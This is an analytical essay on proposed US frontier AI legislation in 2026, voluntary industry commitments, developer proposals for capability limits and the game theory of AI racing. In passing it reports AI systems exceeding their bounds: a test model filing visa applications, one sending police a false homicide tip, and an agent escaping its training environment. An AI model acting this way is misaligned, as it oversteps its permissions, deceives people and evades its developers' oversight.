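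## The frontier AI bills of 2026 and the votes they need

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

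The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, so the current texts are starting points for negotiation in 2027.

### What each bill would require

| Bill | Who examines the models | Power to stop a model | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Energy Department | No deployment until the model meets safety criteria | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
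| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | Temporary emergency orders | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Private verifiers | Government may block dangerous models | Trahan (D) |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Schiff (D) |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary may block a release | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |

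Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the oldest of these bills. A developer could not deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Testing would include red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and evaluations by outside groups. The Energy Department would have to start the programme within 90 days of enactment. Breaches would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets only maximum fines, which a court could reduce to very little. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it, and Legisletter shows no action since.

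The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is much more detailed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three sponsors from each party: Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida for the Republicans, and Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia for the Democrats. Its duties build up in three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

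| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
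| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

To enter a tier, a company must meet both financial tests, which cover the previous 36 months. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need a verifier, even if its models were as dangerous as those of its richer rivals.

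The threshold for computing power has a different weakness, because the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the regulator raise it but not lower it. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could end up below the threshold. The restriction does make sense if the worry is that cheaper computing will bring small companies under the law.

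The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain causes count, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. If a verifier puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, so a model expected to bring $5 billion in benefits passes. A more useful model is therefore allowed to be more dangerous, even if the people it endangers are not the ones who benefit.

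A verifier who found a present or impending catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, its release or the company's own use of it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would also be crimes. A developer that defied a 90-day final order throughout could owe $900 million.

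The bill does much less for people harmed by a model. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes broad immunity for verifiers, with a narrow right to sue them over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill would keep generally applicable state laws in force, so people could presumably still sue a developer for negligence. The regulator would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks.

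In November Trahan released a summary of her revised bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, he spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan. It would be unsurprising if he hesitated over a bill that gives up most of that preemption.

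Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. Under the bill, developers would need a licence to release an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the checking.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three bills. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. This goes further than the FRONTIER Act's fines because injured people could collect, not only the government.

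The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The center could require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This provision would limit how fast a company may build its next model, while the other current bills concentrate on whether a finished model is safe enough. It therefore comes closest to the kind of limit OpenAI's leaders have called for, except that companies could not opt out.

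Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the President signed it at the end of March 2027, they would take effect at the end of September 2028, a few weeks before the presidential election. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so the delay would mostly affect routine testing and the standards.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban has to define what it forbids in terms an inspector can check before anyone has built a superintelligence. The obvious candidates are limits on computing power or on the growth of capabilities, so a ban might need many of the mechanisms in the SAFE AI Act.

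### Licences and emergency orders

These bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company may release a model unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk and can justify the order at a hearing. Under a licensing system, the company must wait until the government approves the model. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act and delay safe ones under licensing.

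Nearly all of these powers would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can dismiss, or to officials below the Secretary. Congress can give the government power to stop a model, but it cannot easily make an unwilling administration use it. A licence gives some protection against neglect, because no model can be released without a decision, but an administration could still approve everything. As another safeguard, the July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in enforce the reporting and verification duties themselves, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would have no say over emergency orders.

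The private verifiers would have a conflict of interest familiar from auditing, because the companies they judge would hire them. The July bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and to disclose their funding. They could lose their licences if models they had approved proved too dangerous, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this conflict by using government staff, but the government would have to compete with the companies for experts.

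### Why Congress would not need an amendment

The income tax needed an amendment to overcome *Pollock*, but no comparable ruling prevents Congress from regulating AI developers. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which includes selling access to a model across the country. The Supreme Court has accepted broad economic regulation under that power since the late 1930s.

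Companies could still challenge particular provisions, and licensing would probably face the most serious free-speech challenge. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules for it were a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, so it is not a precedent, but a developer could make a similar argument about an AI model. The government would reply that it is regulating what a system does, such as breaking into computers, rather than the ideas it expresses. That reply seems stronger for a model that acts on its own than for one that only produces text.

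If a court did treat a model's release as speech, the licensing procedure would matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system must put the burden of proof on the censor, limit any delay and provide a prompt decision from a judge. The July FRONTIER Act comes close to meeting these requirements. Its orders expire within weeks, the Secretary must justify them at an expedited hearing, and the developer can take the case to a federal court in Washington. A licensing law would need similar deadlines, because otherwise the regulator could block a model by delaying its decision.

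Due process is a less serious obstacle. The government normally must give a company notice and a hearing before it takes something valuable from it, but courts have long made exceptions for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy food that the city considered rotten without first hearing from the owner, who could sue afterwards. The July bill would give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too immediate to allow it.

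xAI's pending free-speech appeal in California could also weaken the transparency duties. And the Supreme Court now expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency a power of great economic importance. The express reference to growth in capabilities would help the SAFE AI Act on this point. A vaguer bill that told a regulator to keep AI safe might be easier to pass, but companies would find it easier to attack a growth limit based on it.

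A statute is also easier to undo than an amendment. A later Congress could repeal an AI law through the same process used to pass it, or refuse to fund the regulator. The income tax is vulnerable in the same way, though, because Congress sets it by ordinary law.

### The votes in the next Congress

The morning after the November election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, which would leave Republicans with 44 and 174. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

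| Vote | Needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 261 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| House override | 290 | 261 | 29 |
| Senate override | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Cloture would require votes from one in eleven Republican senators. Overriding a veto would require one in four Republican senators and one in six House Republicans. These are the lowest shares possible under the projection, because 261 Democratic seats was the top of its range for the House. With 250 seats, Democrats would need 40 House Republicans to override a veto. They would need another Republican for each Democrat who votes no, and a party that has just won in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina will probably have some members who are wary of strict regulation.

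The two thresholds are linked because both depend on the President's position. If President Trump said he would sign a bill, four Republican senators would probably be easy to find, but four would not be enough if he threatened a veto. The four-vote gap matters on its own only if the President is willing to sign and nearly all Republican senators oppose the bill, which is unlikely in a party he leads. Democrats could also lower the cloture threshold themselves, since a Senate majority can change how the rule works, but that would not help if the President vetoed the bill.

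In 1909 the Regulars controlled what the Senate voted on, which let Aldrich replace the income tax with his corporation tax. In 2027 Democrats will decide which AI bill comes to a vote, so Republican opponents will not be able to do the same in the Senate. They can still offer an alternative from the White House, as Taft did.

Taft's offer cut the income tax's Republican support in the Senate from nineteen, by his own count, to seven. If an AI bill lost the same share of its Republican support, its sponsors would have to start with eleven Republicans to finish with four. The 1909 vote is only one case, but it suggests that a bill with exactly four Republican supporters would be very vulnerable to a similar offer. A weaker bill with federal audits, no licences and a freeze on state laws might draw one of them away.

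### Possible partners

Progressives such as Sanders and Casar want the strictest limits. Hashim thinks strict liability for developers and a moratorium on new data centres may also be possible in the new Congress. Strict liability means a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful. Either measure would please progressives but could drive away the Republicans whose votes the bill needs.

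Democrats nearer the centre have mostly written bills about inspection. Schiff argued in September that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). LawAI reports that Trahan said the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to work with Obernolte. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and in line to lead it, published six principles for AI legislation in October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Her views may count for more than any of the current drafts, because Senate bills on the subject are likely to go through her committee.

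Among Republicans, Hawley is the clearest example of a populist who wants strict rules. His bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have a federal department test models before companies could deploy them. Its opening lists risks to civil liberties and "healthy labor and other markets" alongside national security. Hawley shares progressives' concern about jobs, and his approval system is close to Schiff's. He would give the work to the Energy Department and Schiff would give it to Commerce, but that difference should be easier to settle than whether to require approval at all.

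National security Republicans worry instead about foreign adversaries. In July, Sen. Jim Banks of Indiana and Rep. Bob Latta of Ohio joined Schiff and another Democrat on a bill against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The bill would help American laboratories share information about such attacks, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). A senator who supports it to protect the laboratories from foreign adversaries might accept secure buildings and government testers, but could easily see a limit on the growth of capabilities as helping China.

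Other Republicans have supported safety rules for their own reasons. Maloy welcomed the SAFE AI Act because it would add outside checks and let Utah set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is working with the California Democrat Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes a supporter who says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and argues that customers will trust a controllable system with more important work. A Republican who wants rapid progress can make this argument for safety rules, but it would not justify deliberately slowing AI development.

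Preemption divides these Republicans from each other as well as from Democrats. Obernolte wanted a single national rule, while Maloy wanted states to keep their powers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws. Much like the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June, it paired strict duties with the override that companies wanted. Days before Stan's report, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. By December, Hashim and colleagues counted the SAFE AI Act as the only bipartisan bill of the three, and its one Republican sponsor had joined a text that left stronger state laws in place.

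Democrats could reach cloture with four Republicans from a single faction. They could write a bill for four populists, with tough testing and nothing for the companies, or for four national security Republicans, with secure facilities and no limits on growth. A veto override would need eleven Republican senators, which would probably require both groups. The only named Republican supporters in the Senate are Hawley and Banks, and Banks has not backed any limit on American developers. In the House, six Republicans (Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin, Maloy, Moran and Latta) have put their names to at least one of these bills, and an override would need almost five times as many.

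The Insurgents of 1909 were closer to agreement than the people who might pass an AI law are now. Cummins and Bailey had already merged their plans into one tax, and they could compromise by changing a number. The AI bills' potential supporters have not yet agreed on a text, and some of their disagreements, such as whether states keep their powers, are harder to compromise on.

### Voters and campaign money

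Voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI, according to a poll published in December by Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' newsletter. That is encouraging for supporters of a limit, but it is weak evidence of support for any particular bill, because a voter can favour a slowdown without having a view on licences or on whether federal law should replace California's. Sponsors also need to know what Republican voters think, since Republican senators hold the deciding votes. Opponents of an AI limit would presumably copy the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment and warn voters of specific losses involving jobs, prices or competition with China.

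Hashim writes that voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres in November. People who vote against a large building near their homes may not care how a laboratory tests its models, but politicians can see from the results that opposing the AI industry can be popular.

The industry's campaign groups did badly in the midterms, while groups that favour safety rules did well. Leading the Future, the best-known industry group, lost the only competitive race it had entered, in South Carolina. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, including in South Carolina, and that national swing could explain the loss even if AI played no part. Hashim does not think AI decided many people's votes. Members may fear industry money more again in 2028, when the swing may go the other way. His colleagues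 expect AI spending in that election to far exceed what groups spent on the midterms.

Politicians in both parties are preparing for AI to matter in the 2028 election. Moran argues that Republicans who want to win that year should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan argues that Democrats should not wait that long. If both parties come to believe that AI will matter in 2028, each has a reason to pass something first, though Republicans may also prefer not to give a Democratic Congress an achievement.

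Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Investors may have been reacting more to the likely limits on data centres than to safety bills. Either way, a fall of that size gives opponents a simple argument that regulation will damage people's savings, and it could influence a president who pays attention to the stock market.

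### What President Trump might sign

In 2025 Trump's administration tried to stop states from regulating AI and offered no federal rules in their place. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to review new frontier models, but only if the developers agreed. When Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft a few days later, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of placing strict requirements on companies.

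That same month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from the public. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this turned a voluntary system into "de facto licensing", without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. In September Trump signed the White House accord. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues now describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does.

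On substance, Trump has moved a long way towards the Democrats' bills. Hashim suspects that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Trump, who hates losing, may replace the advisers who steered him before the election, and that AI companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028. But he wrote this within hours of a landslide, and adds that nothing is certain with Trump.

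Trump might accept strict control of AI companies and still reject a law imposing it. At present his administration can decide case by case which models to restrict. A statute would give the companies deadlines, hearings and judicial review. The July FRONTIER Act would go further and make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who had forced a leading company to withdraw its models without such a process might see these limits as a loss of power.

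The same provision could give the companies a reason to want a law. If Congress passes nothing, they remain subject to an administration that can remove a product from the market with little explanation, rather than regaining the freedom they had in 2024. A developer that would have fought the July bill two years earlier might now prefer it, because the government would have to state its reasons for an order and let the order expire. The companies could then press Republican senators and the President to accept a law. In 1909, the Regulars' opponents had no such help from anyone with a large income.

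They would probably press for the July version, with its temporary orders and its protection from new state rules, rather than the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth. Such a law could pass with far more than four Republican votes. Democrats would then have to decide whether to accept it or hold out for a stronger one. Trump can veto any bill they send him until January 2029, and overriding a veto would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

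## The White House accord and the developers' own proposals for limits

### What the six companies promised

Some frontier developers have made promises about safety without waiting for Congress. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. SpaceX signed because it now owns Elon Musk's xAI, and Nvidia mainly sells the chips that the others use to train their models. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign.

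Each company promised to put "robust internal controls" on its models and to have an internal team and an independent outside auditor check them. A committee of the company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The signatories allowed for a later law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

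Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day he promised never to stifle the growth of AI, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The promised audit is a limited check because the auditor assesses the company's own controls. A company could pass with modest controls that work as designed, and could do better than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day he signed that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

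The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the SI Force, the White House task force that oversees it. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists what each company agreed to do:

| By the end of | Steps |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
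| January 2027 | Adopt at least basic company standards for the controls; try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping the accord |

Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That seems right, because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). None of these promises limits how fast a company can build more capable models.

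### The October order

In October the SI Force tried something closer to a rule. Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

The force's leaders responded with a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full on 9 October in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement requires AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and introduce safeguards against a repeat. The leaders wrote that this process "is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". They addressed the statement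 to all AI companies, including those that had not signed the accord.

But nothing in the text makes that obligation enforceable. The leaders cited no statute and named no penalty. The only agreement they mentioned was the memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, which cannot create duties for a company that never agreed to it. They also did not define an incident, and the only deadline they gave was "immediately". Anthropic had discovered its incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, and it is hard to say whether that would have counted as immediate.

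The order therefore meets only half of the definition of a binding constraint. It applies to companies whether or not they agree, but it sets no penalty for breaches. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. A company would still be unwise to ignore the order, because federal law already punishes fraud and computer intrusion, and the administration had shown in June that it could use export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also helps lead the SI Force, and his agency can sue companies that deceive customers with false promises. These powers come from other laws, though, and none creates a general duty to report. California's SB 53 does require companies to report critical safety incidents, and backs that duty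 with fines.

The force formally began work at a meeting on 15 October, six days after the order appeared. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, one of the force's vice chairs, was to build the system through which laboratories would report. The administration had therefore demanded reports before it had a system for receiving them. The force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but it began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027, about six weeks after the new Congress first sits.

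### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November goes beyond the accord because it would limit how capable a model may become until its developer has adequate safeguards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, as Constantin reported.

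They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of four, and lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and learns from its successes.

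Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if they didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's article a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea, since a rule against passing a threshold without safeguards would be a real limit if somebody set the threshold, but no company can break the rule until then.

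Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and saying he was eager to work on shared measures. His stated aim was to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build better AI systems unsupervised. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements". Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it to set a limit.

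The most serious is that loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the laboratories had agreed never to train a model with a loss below 0.89, the agreement would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

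Kaplan also objects that companies could change their loss figures by adjusting the training mix or the test format. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count and which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Each laboratory currently measures loss with its own code, so 0.89 at OpenAI and 0.89 at Anthropic are not comparable.

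Kaplan suggested tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research instead. OpenAI had never proposed using loss alone, so the disagreement is smaller than it may appear. But several measures are harder to turn into a limit than one, because the companies need a rule for deciding whether to stop when a model passes the threshold on one measure but not the other two.

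| | What a company would commit to | Who would check | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board review | An auditor the company hires | Embarrassment |
| October order | Reporting incidents at once and repairing the harm | The SI Force | Not specified |
| OpenAI's proposal | Staying below a shared limit until safeguards are adequate | Not specified | Not specified |
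| Kaplan's reply | Measuring several kinds of ability and sharing the data | Other laboratories, by comparing data | None, since it is an offer to cooperate |

Anthropic has separately said that it will let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. This could answer the question of who checks developers, at least for Anthropic, but the company would still be admitting the evaluators voluntarily.

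### Why a company may want a limit but not stop alone

A simple game with two companies, A and B, shows why these proposals all depend on what rivals do. Each company either holds back or races. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result.

The market is worth 12 points. If both companies make the same choice, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 3. Racing also endangers everyone, including the companies, so each company loses 2 points for every company that races.

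| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 points by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B. Both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

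Suppose the government always catches a company that races and fines it 2 points. If the other company holds back, racing now brings 5 points instead of 7, which is less than the 6 for holding back. If the other company races, racing brings 0, which is less than the 1 for holding back. Both companies therefore hold back, and each gets 6 without paying a fine. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine has to be more than 2 points for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain from racing.

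In September, Amodei (2026) described much the same problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could produce "a race to the bottom". Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The company expects these numbers to change if laboratories coordinate on slowing down, which suggests that it does not plan to slow down as much on its own.

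Companies do sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped its closed training environment. But a short pause harms a company much less than falling permanently behind, and a company has its own reasons to fix a model it cannot contain. OpenAI has not made the lasting choice to hold back that the game describes.

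### Doubtful rivals and confident leaders

In the basic game, A races even if it completely trusts B. Trust starts to matter when breaking a promise is penalized. Suppose both companies have signed a pledge, and the first to break it loses 2 points because customers, employees and the White House blame it, but nobody blames a company for racing once its rival has started.

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks it |
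|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pledge** | A gets 6 | A gets 1 |
| **A breaks it** | A gets 5 | A gets 2 |

A now wants to keep the pledge if B keeps it and to break it if B breaks it. If A thinks B is 60 percent likely to comply, keeping the pledge is worth 4 points on average and breaking it 3.8. At 40 percent, keeping it is worth 3 and breaking it 3.2. The two choices are worth the same at 50 percent, so A can break a pledge it would have preferred to keep just because it doubts that B will comply.

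The more companies sign, the less likely it is that all of them will comply. If each of the other five signatories is 90 percent likely to comply, independently of the rest, the chance that all five do is about 59 percent. If each is 80 percent likely, it falls to about 33 percent. A single violator may not restart a race, particularly if it is far behind, but one near the front probably would.

Information can help because companies choose repeatedly whether to hold back or race. In the basic game, a company that cheats gains 1 point in the first round, but if its rival notices and races too, each scores 4 points less in every later round than if both had held back. Shared data and outside evaluators would make cheating easier to notice, even without government backing. This deters cheating only if later rounds matter. A company might cheat anyway if it thought a few months' lead would decide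 the race permanently.

Confidence in winning can also lead a company to prefer racing to a limit. Suppose the winner of a race gets all 12 points and the loser gets nothing, while the danger still takes away 4 points from each company. With an even chance of winning, a company can expect 2 points from racing, as before. It prefers racing to a limit worth 6 points only if it is more than 83 percent sure of winning. If it also thinks the danger is small and expects to lose 1 point to it instead of 4, a 59 percent chance is enough. Both companies can believe they have a 59 percent chance of winning the same race, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

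Trump reasoned similarly about countries. On the day of the accord, he explained why he did not want to cooperate much with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

A leading company can also want a limit because it would preserve the company's lead. If the company expects to keep 8 of the 12 points under a limit, it would gain nothing by racing, since even certain victory would bring it 12 points minus 4 for danger. A company that is ahead may therefore be more willing to accept a limit than one that is level with its rivals, whether or not it cares about safety.

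### Why companies ask for limits and resist particular bills

OpenAI fought California's SB 1047, and other companies worked to weaken state bills, although several of their leaders say AI is dangerous. One explanation is that they sincerely object to the bills' details. Kaplan's reply is a good example, because he gave figures others can check and suggested alternatives. Anthropic has also supported actual laws. Amodei lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, and calls for "more serious and binding regulation". He wants the government to require technical testing of frontier models, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

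The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in the summer specified preemption of state laws far more fully than how to measure models, who would assess them, or where to set thresholds. A company worried mainly about badly drafted rules would presumably have specified those parts just as carefully, though OpenAI could answer that governments should design them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by contrast, opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the company's own framework.

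Supporting transparency laws also demands fairly little of a company that already publishes most of what they require. Anthropic stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care, but Musk supported it. His company's later lawsuits challenged state AI laws on other subjects, so they do not contradict his support for the bill.

Critics have long suspected that large companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the company it is meant to restrain. His rivals have grounds for suspicion. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern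 may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A testing system like the one for aircraft would also take a larger share of a small laboratory's revenue than of Anthropic's.

The proposals mostly spare small companies. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Amodei repeatedly argues for fewer hurdles for young companies not working at the frontier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act likewise reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, which suggests they don't think its main effect would be to keep Anthropic ahead of them.

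These exemptions protect a start-up that builds on someone else's model better than they protect a company about to catch up with the leaders. The second company would face the full rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. A wish to hurt rivals therefore seems a poor explanation for what the companies say about small firms, but it seems to better explain their interest in a limit that keeps everyone roughly where they are now.

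The companies may also be trying to delay a law, since a promise to agree on limits later can make one seem less urgent today. Altman and Brockman called for limits without naming one, and the signatories of the accord agreed only that a law may make sense "over time". The auditors have no deadline. The accord could also slow Congress down without anyone intending it, because a Republican senator who dislikes regulation can now say that the companies are already hiring auditors. It could serve the same purpose as Taft's corporation tax in 1909, a milder measure that drew votes away from a stronger one.

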